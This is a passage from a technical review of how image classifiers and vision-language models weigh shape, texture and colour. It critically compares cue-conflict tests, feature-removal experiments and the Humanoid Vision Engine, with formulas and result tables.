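Answers that match neither cue are also common. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. When Kim and colleagues let ImageNet-trained CNNs choose among all their labels, an average of 4% of answers matched the shape and 21% the texture. With a restricted list of labels, the averages were 20% and 30%. Under the restricted list, a network whose first choice is "rabbit" can get credit for "cat" if "rabbit" isn't on the list. The averages imply that shape accounted for roughly 16% of the answers that matched either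 cue with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, so the choice of permitted labels can change the result a great deal.

### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether the preference for texture came from the design of CNNs or from their training pictures. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on these pictures. Its share of shape decisions was 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. They used different style-transfer methods for the training and test pictures, so the network is less likely to have merely learned the quirks of one method.

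A second experiment suggests why ordinary training favours texture. BagNets classify an image using only small, separate patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet included the correct ImageNet class in its top five predictions 70.0% of the time, but only 10.0% of the time when trained and tested on the stylised version of ImageNet. Small patches are often enough to identify the class of an ordinary ImageNet image, so a network can do well without learning whole outlines.

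On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the stylised network's first guess was right 60.2% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. A network trained on both stylised images and photographs, and then on photographs alone, reached 76.7%.

### Objections to the images and to the human experiment

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the design, two of which follow from how style transfer works. The sums in $G$ describe whatever the channels respond to, so style transfer also copies the texture image's colours and short contours. A network that calls the grey, wrinkled cat an elephant may be responding partly to the grey. Geirhos and colleagues themselves pointed out that a texture can contain small shapes, as in the picture of many bottles. A network that answers "bottle" for that texture may well be recognising a bottle's shape.

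Kim and colleagues found signs of the same mixing when they compared networks' performance on the conflict images with their performance on silhouettes and line drawings. Success with the shape cue was mainly related to success on line drawings and barely related to success on silhouettes. Success with the texture cue was also related to success on the pure shape pictures, which shouldn't happen if the texture cue contained only texture.

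The second objection is that the texture covers the background as well as the object. CNNs pool evidence over the whole image, so the background adds evidence for the texture class. Geirhos and colleagues partly tested this in the original study by cutting textures out along the outline of an object and putting them on white. People still mostly chose the shape, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker than when the texture filled the image.

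This check somewhat supports the objection, but the cut-outs changed more than the background. They gave the object an unusually clean outline, which should make its shape easier to identify, but removed the inner contours of the face and limbs, which should make it harder. Baker, Cutler and colleagues note in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that many shape and texture tests use only the outer contour, although inner contours and shading also convey shape.

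The third objection is that people answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them toward shape, especially if they were unsure which cue to follow. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but their images contained no conflict between shape and texture, so the effect of the icons on the 95.9% remains unknown.

Another control from the original study suggests that uncertainty about the task probably doesn't explain most of that figure. Geirhos and colleagues told a separate group to ignore the shape and click on the texture category, but its members still gave shape answers about 70% of the time. The same icons were on the screen and may have contributed to this result.

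A more serious problem with the 95.9% figure for humans is that people often couldn't make out the texture. Kim and colleagues had 88 people identify the cues and measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the original conflict images, kappa was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture. If a participant can't tell that a grey surface is elephant skin, "cat" is the only answer they can give that will count. The figure therefore probably overstates how often people chose shape over a texture they had recognised, though they may well still prefer shape strongly.

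### A defence and a redesign

Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, defends the conclusion that CNNs prefer texture but accepts some of the criticism of the images. Kayyam faults Geirhos and colleagues for texturing the background, and Burgert and colleagues for leaving traces of the attributes they meant to remove. Kayyam's experiment uses much simpler pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. In training, every square is striped and every circle is dotted, so shape or texture alone is enough to tell them apart. The conflict test uses dotted squares and striped circles.

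The networks classified almost every image correctly when shape and texture matched, and followed the texture when the two conflicted. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam concludes that the preference for texture is built into convolution and that more data won't remove it.

The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Kayyam found the same advantage for texture in a vision transformer and in a plain network with no convolution, so convolution can't be the whole cause. The pictures may also contribute, because the shapes varied in size and position while the stripes and dots presumably looked much the same everywhere, which would make texture easier to learn. Geirhos and colleagues had already raised the share of decisions a standard CNN made by shape from 22% to 81% by changing only its training pictures. Kayyam argues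 that such training changes the network's behaviour but not the underlying mechanism, so networks will return to texture on unfamiliar images. That difference would be important, but an experiment on these small pictures can't establish it for networks trained on photographs.

The abstract of the published paper, *Position*, argues more persuasively that evidence that CNNs use shape usually shows them using local fragments of contour, not the overall arrangement. This is compatible with much of what Burgert and colleagues found, since they also emphasise local shape.

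Kim and colleagues rebuilt the test as REFINED-BIAS, which has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes are easiest to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten by texture, such as strawberries. They made each cue as pure as they could, and people agree much more about what they see, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

They also replaced the count of correct answers with a score based on ranks. If $r_i$ is the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking for image $i$, the sensitivity to a cue is

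$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct label scores 1 if the network ranks it first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. Preference for a cue is the sensitivity to that cue divided by the sum of both sensitivities. Kim and colleagues also report the sensitivities themselves, so readers can now tell a network that recognises neither cue from one that recognises both.

ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old images and 0.49, or no preference, on the new ones. This is strong evidence that the original figure depends on the images and the scoring, but weaker evidence that 0.49 is the true value. The shape and texture scores now come from different classes, such as hourglasses and strawberries, and choosing other classes could change the result. Kim and colleagues validated their test partly by checking that training methods expected to encourage reliance on shape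 raised the shape score, which assumes that those expectations were right.

### Newer networks and vision-language models

Most recent figures still come from the original images. They are comparable with one another, but they inherit the problems above.

| Who or what took the test | Share of shape decisions | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | 22.1% | Geirhos and colleagues |
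| ResNet-50, stylised photographs | 81% | Geirhos and colleagues |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | about 60% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| Vision-language models, multiple choice | 52.9–73.8% | Gavrikov and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 70–90% | Lu and colleagues |

CLIP is a vision transformer that learned from pictures paired with captions. Many vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, use it to process images. Gavrikov, Lukasik, Geirhos and colleagues (2024) tested a range of these models in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* When the models were given the 16 categories as a multiple-choice question, their answers matched either the shape or the texture 78.9% of the time on average. Their shape shares are therefore based on far more usable answers than those of the CNNs that Kim and colleagues tested. Models released since 2024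 may differ.

Gavrikov and colleagues then changed only the wording of the question. Asking for the texture lowered the share of shape decisions, while asking for the shape often made little difference. Using prompts optimised by another language model, they moved one model's shape share between 49% and 72%, with little effect on how often it recognised either cue. They searched for these prompts on the test images, so the range may not carry over to other images. Still, a vision-language model's shape share is hard to interpret without knowing the prompt.

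The highest shape shares come from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025), which trained networks on images that were at first blurred, faint in colour and stripped of weak contrasts. The images then improved on a schedule based on measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. On ecoset, a set of 1.5 million photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape share of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. One version of the schedule raised these to 70% and 65.0%. A stricter version raised the shape share to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the version most favourable to shape reached 90%.

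Blur mattered much less than contrast. Training in which only sharpness developed gave a shape share of 41%, compared with 73% when only contrast sensitivity developed. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts mostly carry an object's overall structure and weak ones its texture, so a network that can't detect weak contrasts early in training has to learn structure first. Most of these figures come from a single trained network per setting, but the effect is large and recurred in eight other network designs, including transformers.

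Lu and colleagues also found that a high shape share doesn't guarantee that a network recognises overall shape. They tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a large figure. A ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs identified the figure 14.3% of the time, and their own most shape-oriented network did so 36.2% of the time. The network trained on stylised photographs grouped the pictures mainly by scene, despite its high shape share on the conflict images.

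How often a network follows texture in a conflict image also depends on whether the competing shape is familiar. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026), a ResNet-50 followed the texture in 55.1% of conflict images with familiar shapes and in 70.3% of those with unfamiliar ones. The network was the same in both cases, so part of its apparent preference for texture came from the lack of a familiar shape to use instead.

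### Why preference isn't reliance

The conflict test measures cue preference by counting how often a network's answer matches the image's shape and how often it matches the texture. A network that gives texture 51% of the weight and shape 49% on every image would score 0% for shape, the same as a network that ignores shape. But the first network may still recognise a cat by its outline when poor light hides the fur, much as the invented model that took a yellow tomato for a lemon could still recognise a grey tomato.

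A classifier can therefore strongly prefer texture and still rely heavily on shape. Burgert and colleagues removed attributes from ordinary photographs and report that classifiers relied heavily on local shape. Jiang and colleagues dispute that result but agree that it wouldn't contradict the conflict test. Likewise, people's preference for shape doesn't show that they would do badly without it.

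The conflict test also can't measure the effect of colour, because it leaves colour mixed in with texture. And it needs classes that have both a recognisable outline and a recognisable surface. Burgert and colleagues point out that this rules out many uses of image classifiers, including telling flowers apart, reading medical scans and sorting satellite images.

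## Removing shape, texture or colour and measuring the loss of accuracy

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with one that uses ordinary photographs. They weakened one attribute in every photograph and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost. The test measures how much the classifier relies on colour as well as on shape and texture, and people can take it too.

In their best-known result, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after they smoothed away much of the texture in the photographs, but only 28% after they cut the photographs into small squares and rearranged them. They concluded that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture and depend mainly on local shape. How well the two percentages support this conclusion depends on what the smoothing and cutting did to the images.

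### Two operations for each attribute

To remove shape, patch shuffle cuts the image into a grid of squares and puts them back in random order. In an image 224 pixels wide, a 3 by 3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. A dog's head may stay whole but end up below its feet, so Burgert and colleagues count this as removing global shape. A 6 by 6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and cuts through the head as well, which they count as removing local shape. The finer grid also destroys the outline, so the local-shape result includes the loss of global shape. Patch rotation, the alternative, turns each square in place, so contours no longer meet at the borders.

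For texture, the bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

$$\hat{I}_p=\frac{\sum_q w_{pq}I_q}{\sum_q w_{pq}},\qquad w_{pq}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}-\frac{\lVert I_p-I_q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

Here $I_p$ is the colour of pixel $p$, and $q$ runs over the neighbours in a window 12 pixels across. A neighbour counts for less if it is far away or has a very different colour. Burgert and colleagues set $\sigma_s$ to 75 pixels, so distance hardly matters within the window. They set $\sigma_c$ to 170, so a neighbour whose colour differs by 170 units still has 61% of the weight of an identical one. The filter therefore smooths fur and grass, keeps strong edges and blurs faint ones. Gaussian blur, the alternative, weights neighbours by distance alone, so it softens all edges.

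Greyscale conversion removes colour by replacing each pixel with its grey equivalent. Channel shuffle swaps the red, green and blue values, which might turn the blue pixel (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) into a green one (0.4, 0.8, 0.2). Burgert and colleagues describe this as leaving intensity unaltered, which is true of the plain average of the three values. But under the common television weighting, this pixel's grey level rises from 0.39 to 0.61. Channel shuffle also introduces wrong colours, which greyscale conversion does not.

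### Checking what each operation removed

Burgert and colleagues checked the shape and texture operations on 800 ImageNet photographs with four measures, all computed on grey levels. Two of them concern texture. Local variance is the average variance of brightness within small windows, and fine texture raises it. High-frequency energy is the share of the image's energy in the finest waves of its Fourier transform. Both are divided by the original image's value and capped at 1.

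The other two measures concern shape. Edge similarity compares maps of edge strength from the original and altered images. Gradient correlation measures how closely horizontal and vertical changes in brightness match between the two images. An unaltered image scores 1 on all four measures. The table gives the average of each pair.

| Operation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
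| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Median filter | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Box blur | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Non-local means denoising | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Patch shuffle, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Patch rotation, 6 by 6 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

Burgert and colleagues used the bilateral filter in their main experiments because it offered the best compromise between removing texture and preserving shape. It still leaves about half the texture by these measures, and they acknowledge that their operations only reduce attributes. Non-local means denoising, which Nauta and colleagues used on their bird images, removed the least texture of the five filters. Burgert and colleagues ran it at strength 20, while Nauta and colleagues used 10 and later 4. Such weak texture removal is another reason to doubt that a low texture score in the bird study means the network ignored texture.

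The 1.00 for patch shuffle rules out a loss of texture on these measures, but not a change. Shuffling creates hard edges along the borders of the squares, which should add fine detail, but a ratio capped at 1 can't show an increase. The shape measures react to any displacement, as the test with the five-pixel shift showed, so 0.18 probably overstates how much shape the squares lost. None of the four measures shows whether the texture and shape operations preserved colour.

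### Relative accuracy

Burgert and colleagues divide each classifier's accuracy on altered photographs by its accuracy on the originals, because some classifiers make more mistakes than others even on unaltered photographs. ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the originals correctly and about 26.3% of the photographs with local shape removed, so its relative accuracy was 0.263/0.954, or about 0.28.

In their second experiment, which compares datasets with different numbers of classes, they also subtract the accuracy of guessing:

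$$\frac{A_{\text{altered}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

A score of 1 then means no loss of accuracy, and 0 means the model does no better than chance. With 16 categories, chance is 1/16, and the same ResNet-50 result would become 0.22. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the correction makes almost no difference.

### People and networks on the same photographs

The first experiment used 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories, 800 in all. Each photograph had an original version and four altered ones, which removed global shape, local shape, texture and colour respectively. Each of the 20 participants saw every photograph once, in one of its five versions, so four people judged each version. As in the conflict test, the photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. Participants then chose a category name or clicked "not clear". To catch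 inattentive participants, the experiment included a message every 100 trials with an instruction to click a particular wrong answer.

Twelve networks classified the same images. The table gives relative accuracy for people and eight of the networks, with ordinary accuracy on the original images in the last column.

| | Global shape removed | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed | Originals |
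|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (CNN) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| EfficientNet (CNN) | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| MobileNetV3 (CNN) | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ViT | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
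| DeiT (transformer) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

People and networks lost the most accuracy from the 6 by 6 shuffle. The ordinary ResNet-50 lost far more than people did, but a modern training recipe removed much of this difference without changing the network's design. CLIP came closest to people. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from captions favours the meaning of a picture over its low-level details.

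The result for ResNet-50 counts somewhat against the idea that CNNs only add up evidence from tiny patches, as BagNets do. The 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 60% of 9-pixel-wide patches intact, and the rest straddle a border between squares. A network that used only such patches would keep more than half its evidence. ResNet-50 lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy, so it probably uses larger structures as well, unless the broken patches or something else about the shuffled images interferes with its classification.

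The table gives less support to the claim that CNNs lack a texture bias if shape means the outline of the whole object. All but EfficientNet of the twelve networks lost more accuracy from the texture filter than from the 3 by 3 shuffle, whereas people lost more from the shuffle. These differences are mostly small, and the operations may not be equally strong, but they fit the older view that people depend more on overall shape than networks do.

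Burgert and colleagues report that the differences between people and the ordinary ResNet-50 are statistically significant for every attribute. Their effect sizes range from 8.7 to 39.8, far above the 0.8 conventionally considered large. Each effect size is the average difference across only four pairs of values, divided by the spread of those differences, so it mostly reflects how little the differences varied. The differences in relative accuracy are more informative, at 0.49 for local shape, 0.18 for texture and 0.08 for colour.

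The scoring rule also affects the comparison. For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all ImageNet classes within a category and accepted an answer only if the total exceeded 0.5. A network that gave "dog" 0.45 and every other category much less was marked wrong. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the local-shape result rose from 0.28 to 0.36 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and from 0.65 to 0.75 for ConvNeXtV2. The order of the attributes stayed the same, as they point out, but ConvNeXtV2 nearly matched people's score of 0.76.

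### Photographs that ResNet-50 found easy

To assemble the 800 photographs, Burgert and colleagues chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. They added some by hand for aeroplanes, knives and ovens, because the network had classified too few of these confidently.

This selection did not take people's confidence into account, and it could distort the comparison with them in either direction. A photograph that starts at a probability of 0.999 can lose much more evidence before it falls below 0.5 than one that starts at 0.6, which would make ResNet-50 look less reliant on each attribute than it usually is. But the selection probably also favours photographs in which the cues the network relies on most are unusually clear, and removing those cues could then reduce its accuracy more than usual.

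Results on the whole of ImageNet suggest that the safety margin matters, at least for texture and colour. Averaged over all 1,000 classes, relative accuracy was 0.62 with texture removed, compared with 0.80 on the selected photographs, and 0.24 with local shape removed, compared with 0.28. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) reports that converting ImageNet's validation photographs to greyscale lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-34, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 73.9% to 62.4%. That is a relative accuracy of 0.84, compared with 0.92 for ResNet-50 on the selected photographs. Part of the difference comes from the task, because telling one breed of dog from another is harder than telling dogs from boats. Even so, the first experiment probably understates how much networks need texture and colour on typical photographs.

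Easy photographs also make it hard to tell what people rely on. Participants' relative accuracy of 0.999 without colour shows that they could name these objects in greyscale, but not that they ignore colour. The tomato classifier likewise used colour but could still recognise a grey tomato. Harder photographs or a measure of response time might have revealed an effect of removing colour. Burgert and colleagues caution that brief exposures and a short list of categories may not represent everyday vision.

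### Hard edges and familiar cuts

Shuffling the squares of an image creates straight lines along their borders that the original photograph doesn't have. Burgert and colleagues tested whether these lines alone could explain the loss of accuracy. They cut two-pixel-wide strips along the borders in a shuffled image and pasted them over the intact photograph. The result has the grid lines of a shuffled image but keeps every square in its place.

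With an 8 by 8 grid, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the lines alone and 0.07 with the full shuffle. Burgert and colleagues rightly conclude that the lines don't explain the whole effect. But the lines alone produced about half of the full loss for this network, two-thirds for the ResNet-50 with modern training (0.55 with lines, 0.34 shuffled) and only a seventh for ConvNeXtV2 (0.91 and 0.35). The lines also interrupt some real contours, so not all of this loss is an artefact. Still, the local-shape scores of different networks partly reflect how well each one tolerates artificial lines.

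Networks can learn that tolerance in training. Burgert and colleagues warn that some training methods resemble the operations they use to remove features, and their appendix lists the settings for each network. One such method, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, so the network learns to classify pictures with hard internal borders. Without local shape, seven of the eight networks listed with CutMix kept between 0.61 and 0.76 of their accuracy, and the eighth kept 0.44. The four listed without it kept between 0.22 and 0.42.

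The networks differ in many other ways, so CutMix may not be the cause. But networks trained with it may have learned to ignore the cuts, which would explain much of the improvement more simply than a change in which attributes they use. Training the same ResNet-50 with and without CutMix, and changing nothing else, would test this. Burgert and colleagues leave separating the effects of design and training to later work.

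### Natural, medical and satellite images

In the second experiment, Burgert and colleagues tested whether reliance on shape, texture and colour depends on the subject of the images. They used ResNet-50 throughout, with five datasets each of natural photographs (including flowers, pets and everyday objects), medical images and satellite images, and increased the strength of each operation step by step. For the natural photographs, they fine-tuned a network already trained on ImageNet, while for the medical and satellite images they trained from scratch.

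On natural photographs, removing local shape reduced accuracy the most, while removing texture or colour reduced it only slightly. Results varied more on medical images. Removing colour caused a large drop on most of the datasets, which is plausible for skin lesions and stained tissue, where colour helps with diagnosis. It made no difference on the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Removing texture lowered accuracy for tissue and blood cells but hardly for skin or retinas. On satellite images, removing texture lowered accuracy substantially on all five datasets, perhaps because fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline. Removing colour also lowered accuracy.

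Training explains part of the difference between the fields. Networks trained from scratch on natural photographs depended more on texture and colour than fine-tuned ones did. When Burgert and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet for the satellite images, the loss of accuracy from removing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%. But the broad differences between the fields remained, and similar patterns appeared with patch rotation, Gaussian blur and channel shuffle. The main exceptions were skin lesions and blood cells, where accuracy fell less when patches were rotated than when they were shuffled. For skin lesions, it also fell more with channel shuffle than with greyscale.

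The medical results are less certain where the network was weak to start with. On the retinal images, its accuracy averaged over the five classes was 44%, compared with 20% for guessing. Each percentage point of lost accuracy therefore becomes a loss of about four points on the chance-corrected scale, which makes small fluctuations look large.

### Class by class, and two attributes at a time

A minority of classes with extreme results could skew an average over ImageNet, so Burgert and colleagues computed relative accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes. ResNet-50 depended more on local shape than on texture in 88.0% of classes, more on local shape than on colour in 94.2%, and more on texture than on colour in 77.6%.

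The classes that depended unusually little on local shape include corn, zebra, spider's web, stone wall and guacamole. Most of these have a pattern or surface that looks much the same after the squares are shuffled, so this result is what we should see if patch shuffle works as intended. Classes with unusually high texture reliance include bath towels, alligators and a rattlesnake, which is also plausible.

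The colour list is stranger because it includes sunglasses, ladles, coffeepots and chains, none of which has a typical colour. Greyscale conversion may have removed the contrast between these objects and their backgrounds, or the network may use the colour of the scene. Some of these classes may also be on the list by chance, because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 photographs per class, which gives an accuracy of 75% a standard error of about 6 points.

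Burgert and colleagues also removed two attributes at once from the natural photographs, using the fine-tuned networks. Accuracy was highest when only shape remained and lower when only texture remained. The networks could classify almost nothing when only colour remained. This supports the ranking from the single operations, but the bilateral filter leaves about half the texture, so the "shape only" photographs did not isolate shape. The poor "colour only" result is more convincing, because the networks failed even with this remaining texture.

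### Re-runs and criticism in 2026

Jiang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without human participants. They assembled 800 photographs by the same protocol. They replaced patch shuffle with grid distortion, which bends the image smoothly, because shuffling mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background and creates breaks at the borders. For texture, they used Gaussian blur instead of the bilateral filter.

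In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the finding on colour held up but the finding on shape did not. Greyscale conversion reduced accuracy less than distortion or blurring did in all ten of their networks. At the settings they chose as representative, five CNNs kept on average 91% of their accuracy without colour, 72% after distortion and 68% after blurring. All five also lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion when the two were applied at matched strengths. The new operations alone could account for some of the reversal, because distortion adds no hard edges, and Gaussian blur removes more texture than the bilateral filter but also more shape. At the least, the dominance of local shape depends on how an experimenter removes shape and texture.

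Kihara and colleagues applied similar operations to a ResNet-34 that they had trained partly to imitate a network trained on event-camera data. An event camera records only changes in brightness, which emphasises edges. The new network kept 93% of its accuracy in greyscale, compared with 84% for an ordinary ResNet-34, and followed shape more often in conflict images. It also lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network as they shuffled the images more finely. The new network therefore showed both more reliance on shape and more preference for it, although Kihara and colleagues treat the two tests as complementary rather than interchangeable.

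Kim and colleagues object that Burgert and colleagues' method doesn't fully account for low-level texture. They also tested it on ResNet-50s trained in ways that should increase their reliance on shape, for example on images with altered textures. They expected its measure to move towards shape, but it didn't, even for the networks whose training targeted shape most directly. Those networks did move towards shape on Kim and colleagues' own benchmark.

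This is a reasonable warning against using relative accuracy to rank networks by how well they use shape, but weaker evidence that the method fails to measure reliance. A network that has become better at recognising shape may also recognise it from fragments, so shuffling the squares would reduce its accuracy less. Relative accuracy would then show this improvement as lower reliance on shape.

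## Networks that process colour, texture and shape separately

Filters, shuffles and style transfer all change more in an image than the attribute they target. Researchers can avoid altering test images by building a network in which one part receives only colour, for example, and another only shape. They then have to work out how much each part contributes to the network's answer. The Humanoid Vision Engine separates shape, texture and colour, while LucidPPN separates colour from the other two.

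### The three inputs of the Humanoid Vision Engine

Ge and colleagues introduced the engine in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. They modelled it loosely on human vision, which processes different attributes along partly separate pathways. The paper's appendix explains how the engine prepares a photograph.

The engine first isolates the object. A segmentation program proposes masks, each covering one thing in the photograph. A Grad-CAM heat map from a trained CNN marks the pixels with above-median influence, and the engine keeps the mask with the largest share of its area in that region. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this step can fail. If the CNN recognises boats by the water around them, the engine may keep the water instead of the boat.

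The engine then makes three reduced images of the object.

For shape, another trained network estimates the distance to each point in the scene, and the engine multiplies this depth map by the mask. The result is a greyscale image that shows the object's outline and three-dimensional form but is meant to contain no colour or surface pattern.

For texture, the engine converts the object to greyscale, cuts it into nine squares and keeps those that lie more than 99% inside the object. If fewer than four qualify, it cuts the object into 16, 25 or more smaller squares. It then picks four at random and joins them into one image.

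For colour, it uses phase scrambling. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength $r$ and a phase $\theta$ that determines where its crests lie. The engine keeps the strengths and adds random amounts to the phases,

$$r\,e^{i\theta}\;\rightarrow\; r\,e^{i(\theta+p\varphi)}$$

where $\varphi$ is random and $p$, between 0 and 1, sets how thoroughly the phases are scrambled. With full scrambling the object dissolves into a cloudy pattern in roughly the original colours.

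The texture image contains some local shape, although Ge and colleagues describe the three images as disentangled. With the nine-square grid, each texture patch is a third as wide as the object, which is large enough to show an eye or most of a wheel.

The colour image in turn contains some texture. Scrambling keeps the strengths of the waves, which depend on how coarse a pattern is and in which direction it runs, so a zebra's stripes leave a trace. Some programs use the same operation to generate more of a fine-grained texture from a sample. Scrambling preserves only the average and spread of each colour channel, not the full distribution of pixel colours as Ge and colleagues write, and the engine then rescales the result. For example, a black-and-white zebra comes out mostly in shades of grey.

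They also tried a purer colour image, made by sorting the pixels into 27 standard colours and drawing a stripe for each, with its width proportional to that colour's share of the object. It gave worse results than phase scrambling. They point out that rounding to 27 colours can lose information. The stripes also lack the texture that remains in a scrambled image.

### From three encoders to a contribution

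Ge and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 encoders, each to classify objects from only one kind of reduced image. They then froze the encoders, joined their outputs and trained two further layers to convert these into one probability per class.

To divide the credit for an answer, they multiply each feature by the gradient of the class probability with respect to it. If $V_{s,m}$ is the $m$-th number from the shape encoder and $p^k$ the probability of class $k$, the contribution of shape is

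$$S_s^k=\max\left(0,\;\sum_m \frac{\partial p^k}{\partial V_{s,m}}\,V_{s,m}\right)$$

with the same formula for texture and colour. Each product estimates how much probability would disappear if that feature dropped to zero, assuming that the response is a straight line.

Suppose each encoder produces two numbers. The shape features are 2 and 1 with gradients of 0.10 and −0.05, which gives a sum of 0.15. The texture features are 1 and 3 with gradients of 0.02 and 0.01, which gives 0.05. The colour features are 4 and 1 with gradients of −0.02 and 0.03, which gives −0.05, and the formula sets this to zero. Shape then gets 75% of the credit, texture 25% and colour none. The formula treats colour as if it had no effect on the probability, although it counted against the class.

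Ge and colleagues average the contributions over the images of each class, and then over classes, to get a global score. If they convert the averages to percentages afterwards, as their description suggests, images that the network classifies less confidently count for more. With two classes, every gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.24 at a probability of 0.6 and about 0.01 at 0.99, so an image at 0.6 would count about 24 times as much as one at 0.99, other things being equal. The split between attributes within a single image would not change.

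### Results on the three ImageNet subsets

Ge and colleagues tested the engine on their ImageNet subsets for shape (12 classes), texture (14 classes) and colour (17 classes). Each class had about 800 training images and 200 test images.

With all three encoders, the engine correctly classified 95%, 91% and 92% of the images in the three subsets. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained on full-colour images of the isolated objects reached 97%, 96% and 95%. Together, the reduced images therefore contain most of the information needed to tell these classes apart.

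The table also shows how many points of accuracy the engine lost without each attribute, and how well people classified the reduced images.

| Subset | Attribute | Encoder alone | Contribution | Points lost without it | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Shape | 90% | 47% | 9 | 90.0% |
| | Texture | 84% | 34% | 3 | 49.0% |
| | Colour | 71% | 19% | 1 | 16.8% |
| Texture | Shape | 64% | 5% | 7 | 33.1% |
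| | Texture | 81% | 65% | 10 | 40.0% |
| | Colour | 65% | 30% | 1 | 11.1% |
| Colour | Shape | 70% | 11% | 5 | 32.3% |
| | Texture | 73% | 19% | 4 | 19.7% |
| | Colour | 82% | 70% | 9 | 46.5% |

In each subset, the expected attribute has the highest value in every column. This is a useful check on the method, because a formula that gave shape the highest value for the colour subset would be hard to trust. But Ge and colleagues picked the classes by hand to produce this pattern, so it isn't a discovery about ImageNet, and other classes might not show it.

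The encoders' accuracies also suggest that the reduced images contain more than the single feature each was meant to isolate. The texture encoder was 84% accurate on the shape subset and 81% on the texture subset. The shape subset includes jeeps, convertibles and beach wagons, whose texture patches may well show wheels and windows. The colour encoder correctly identified 71% of the images in the same subset, where guessing would give 8%. Cars of one type come in many colours, so some of that success probably comes from patterns that survived the scrambling.

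The contributions and the losses of accuracy agree only on the most important attribute, although Ge and colleagues call the two measures consistent. In the texture subset, colour gets 30% of the credit, but removing it lowers the engine's accuracy by only 1 point, while shape gets 5% and removing it lowers accuracy by 7 points. This may be because the scrambled images largely repeat information in the texture patches, so the engine uses them but can do without them, whereas the depth map contains information that the other two images lack.

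The shares also depend on how the network combines the encoders. When Ge and colleagues replaced the two combining layers with simple averaging and one output layer, colour's share in the colour subset rose from 70% to 95%, and shape's fell from 11% to 1%. The attributes stayed in the same order in all three subsets, which supports using the shares to rank them. Choosing different texture patches at random changed the shares much less, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 3.6 points over ten runs.

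### Birds and toy vehicles

The findings on other datasets are more informative because nobody selected their classes for one attribute. On Caltech-UCSD Birds, which Nauta and colleagues used for their five-attribute scores, Ge and colleagues found that colour contributed 58%, and shape and texture 21% each. They consider this reasonable because birds have similar shapes and all have feathers.

The contributions differ widely between species, so the average can be misleading for any one of them. Colour accounts for 99.2% of the contribution for the Kentucky Warbler but only 20.4% for the American Pipit, a streaky brown bird for which texture accounts for 72.7%. The highest share for shape is 44.8%, for Bewick's Wren.

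On iLab-20M, a dataset of toy vehicles, the overall shares were almost equal, at 35% for shape, 32% for texture and 33% for colour. For single classes, shape led for boats (40%) and colour led for military vehicles (52%), because the military toys are always green. Real military vehicles can also be sand-coloured or grey, so this result applies to the toys more than to military vehicles in general. That fits the engine's stated purpose of summarising how much each attribute contributes to a given dataset.

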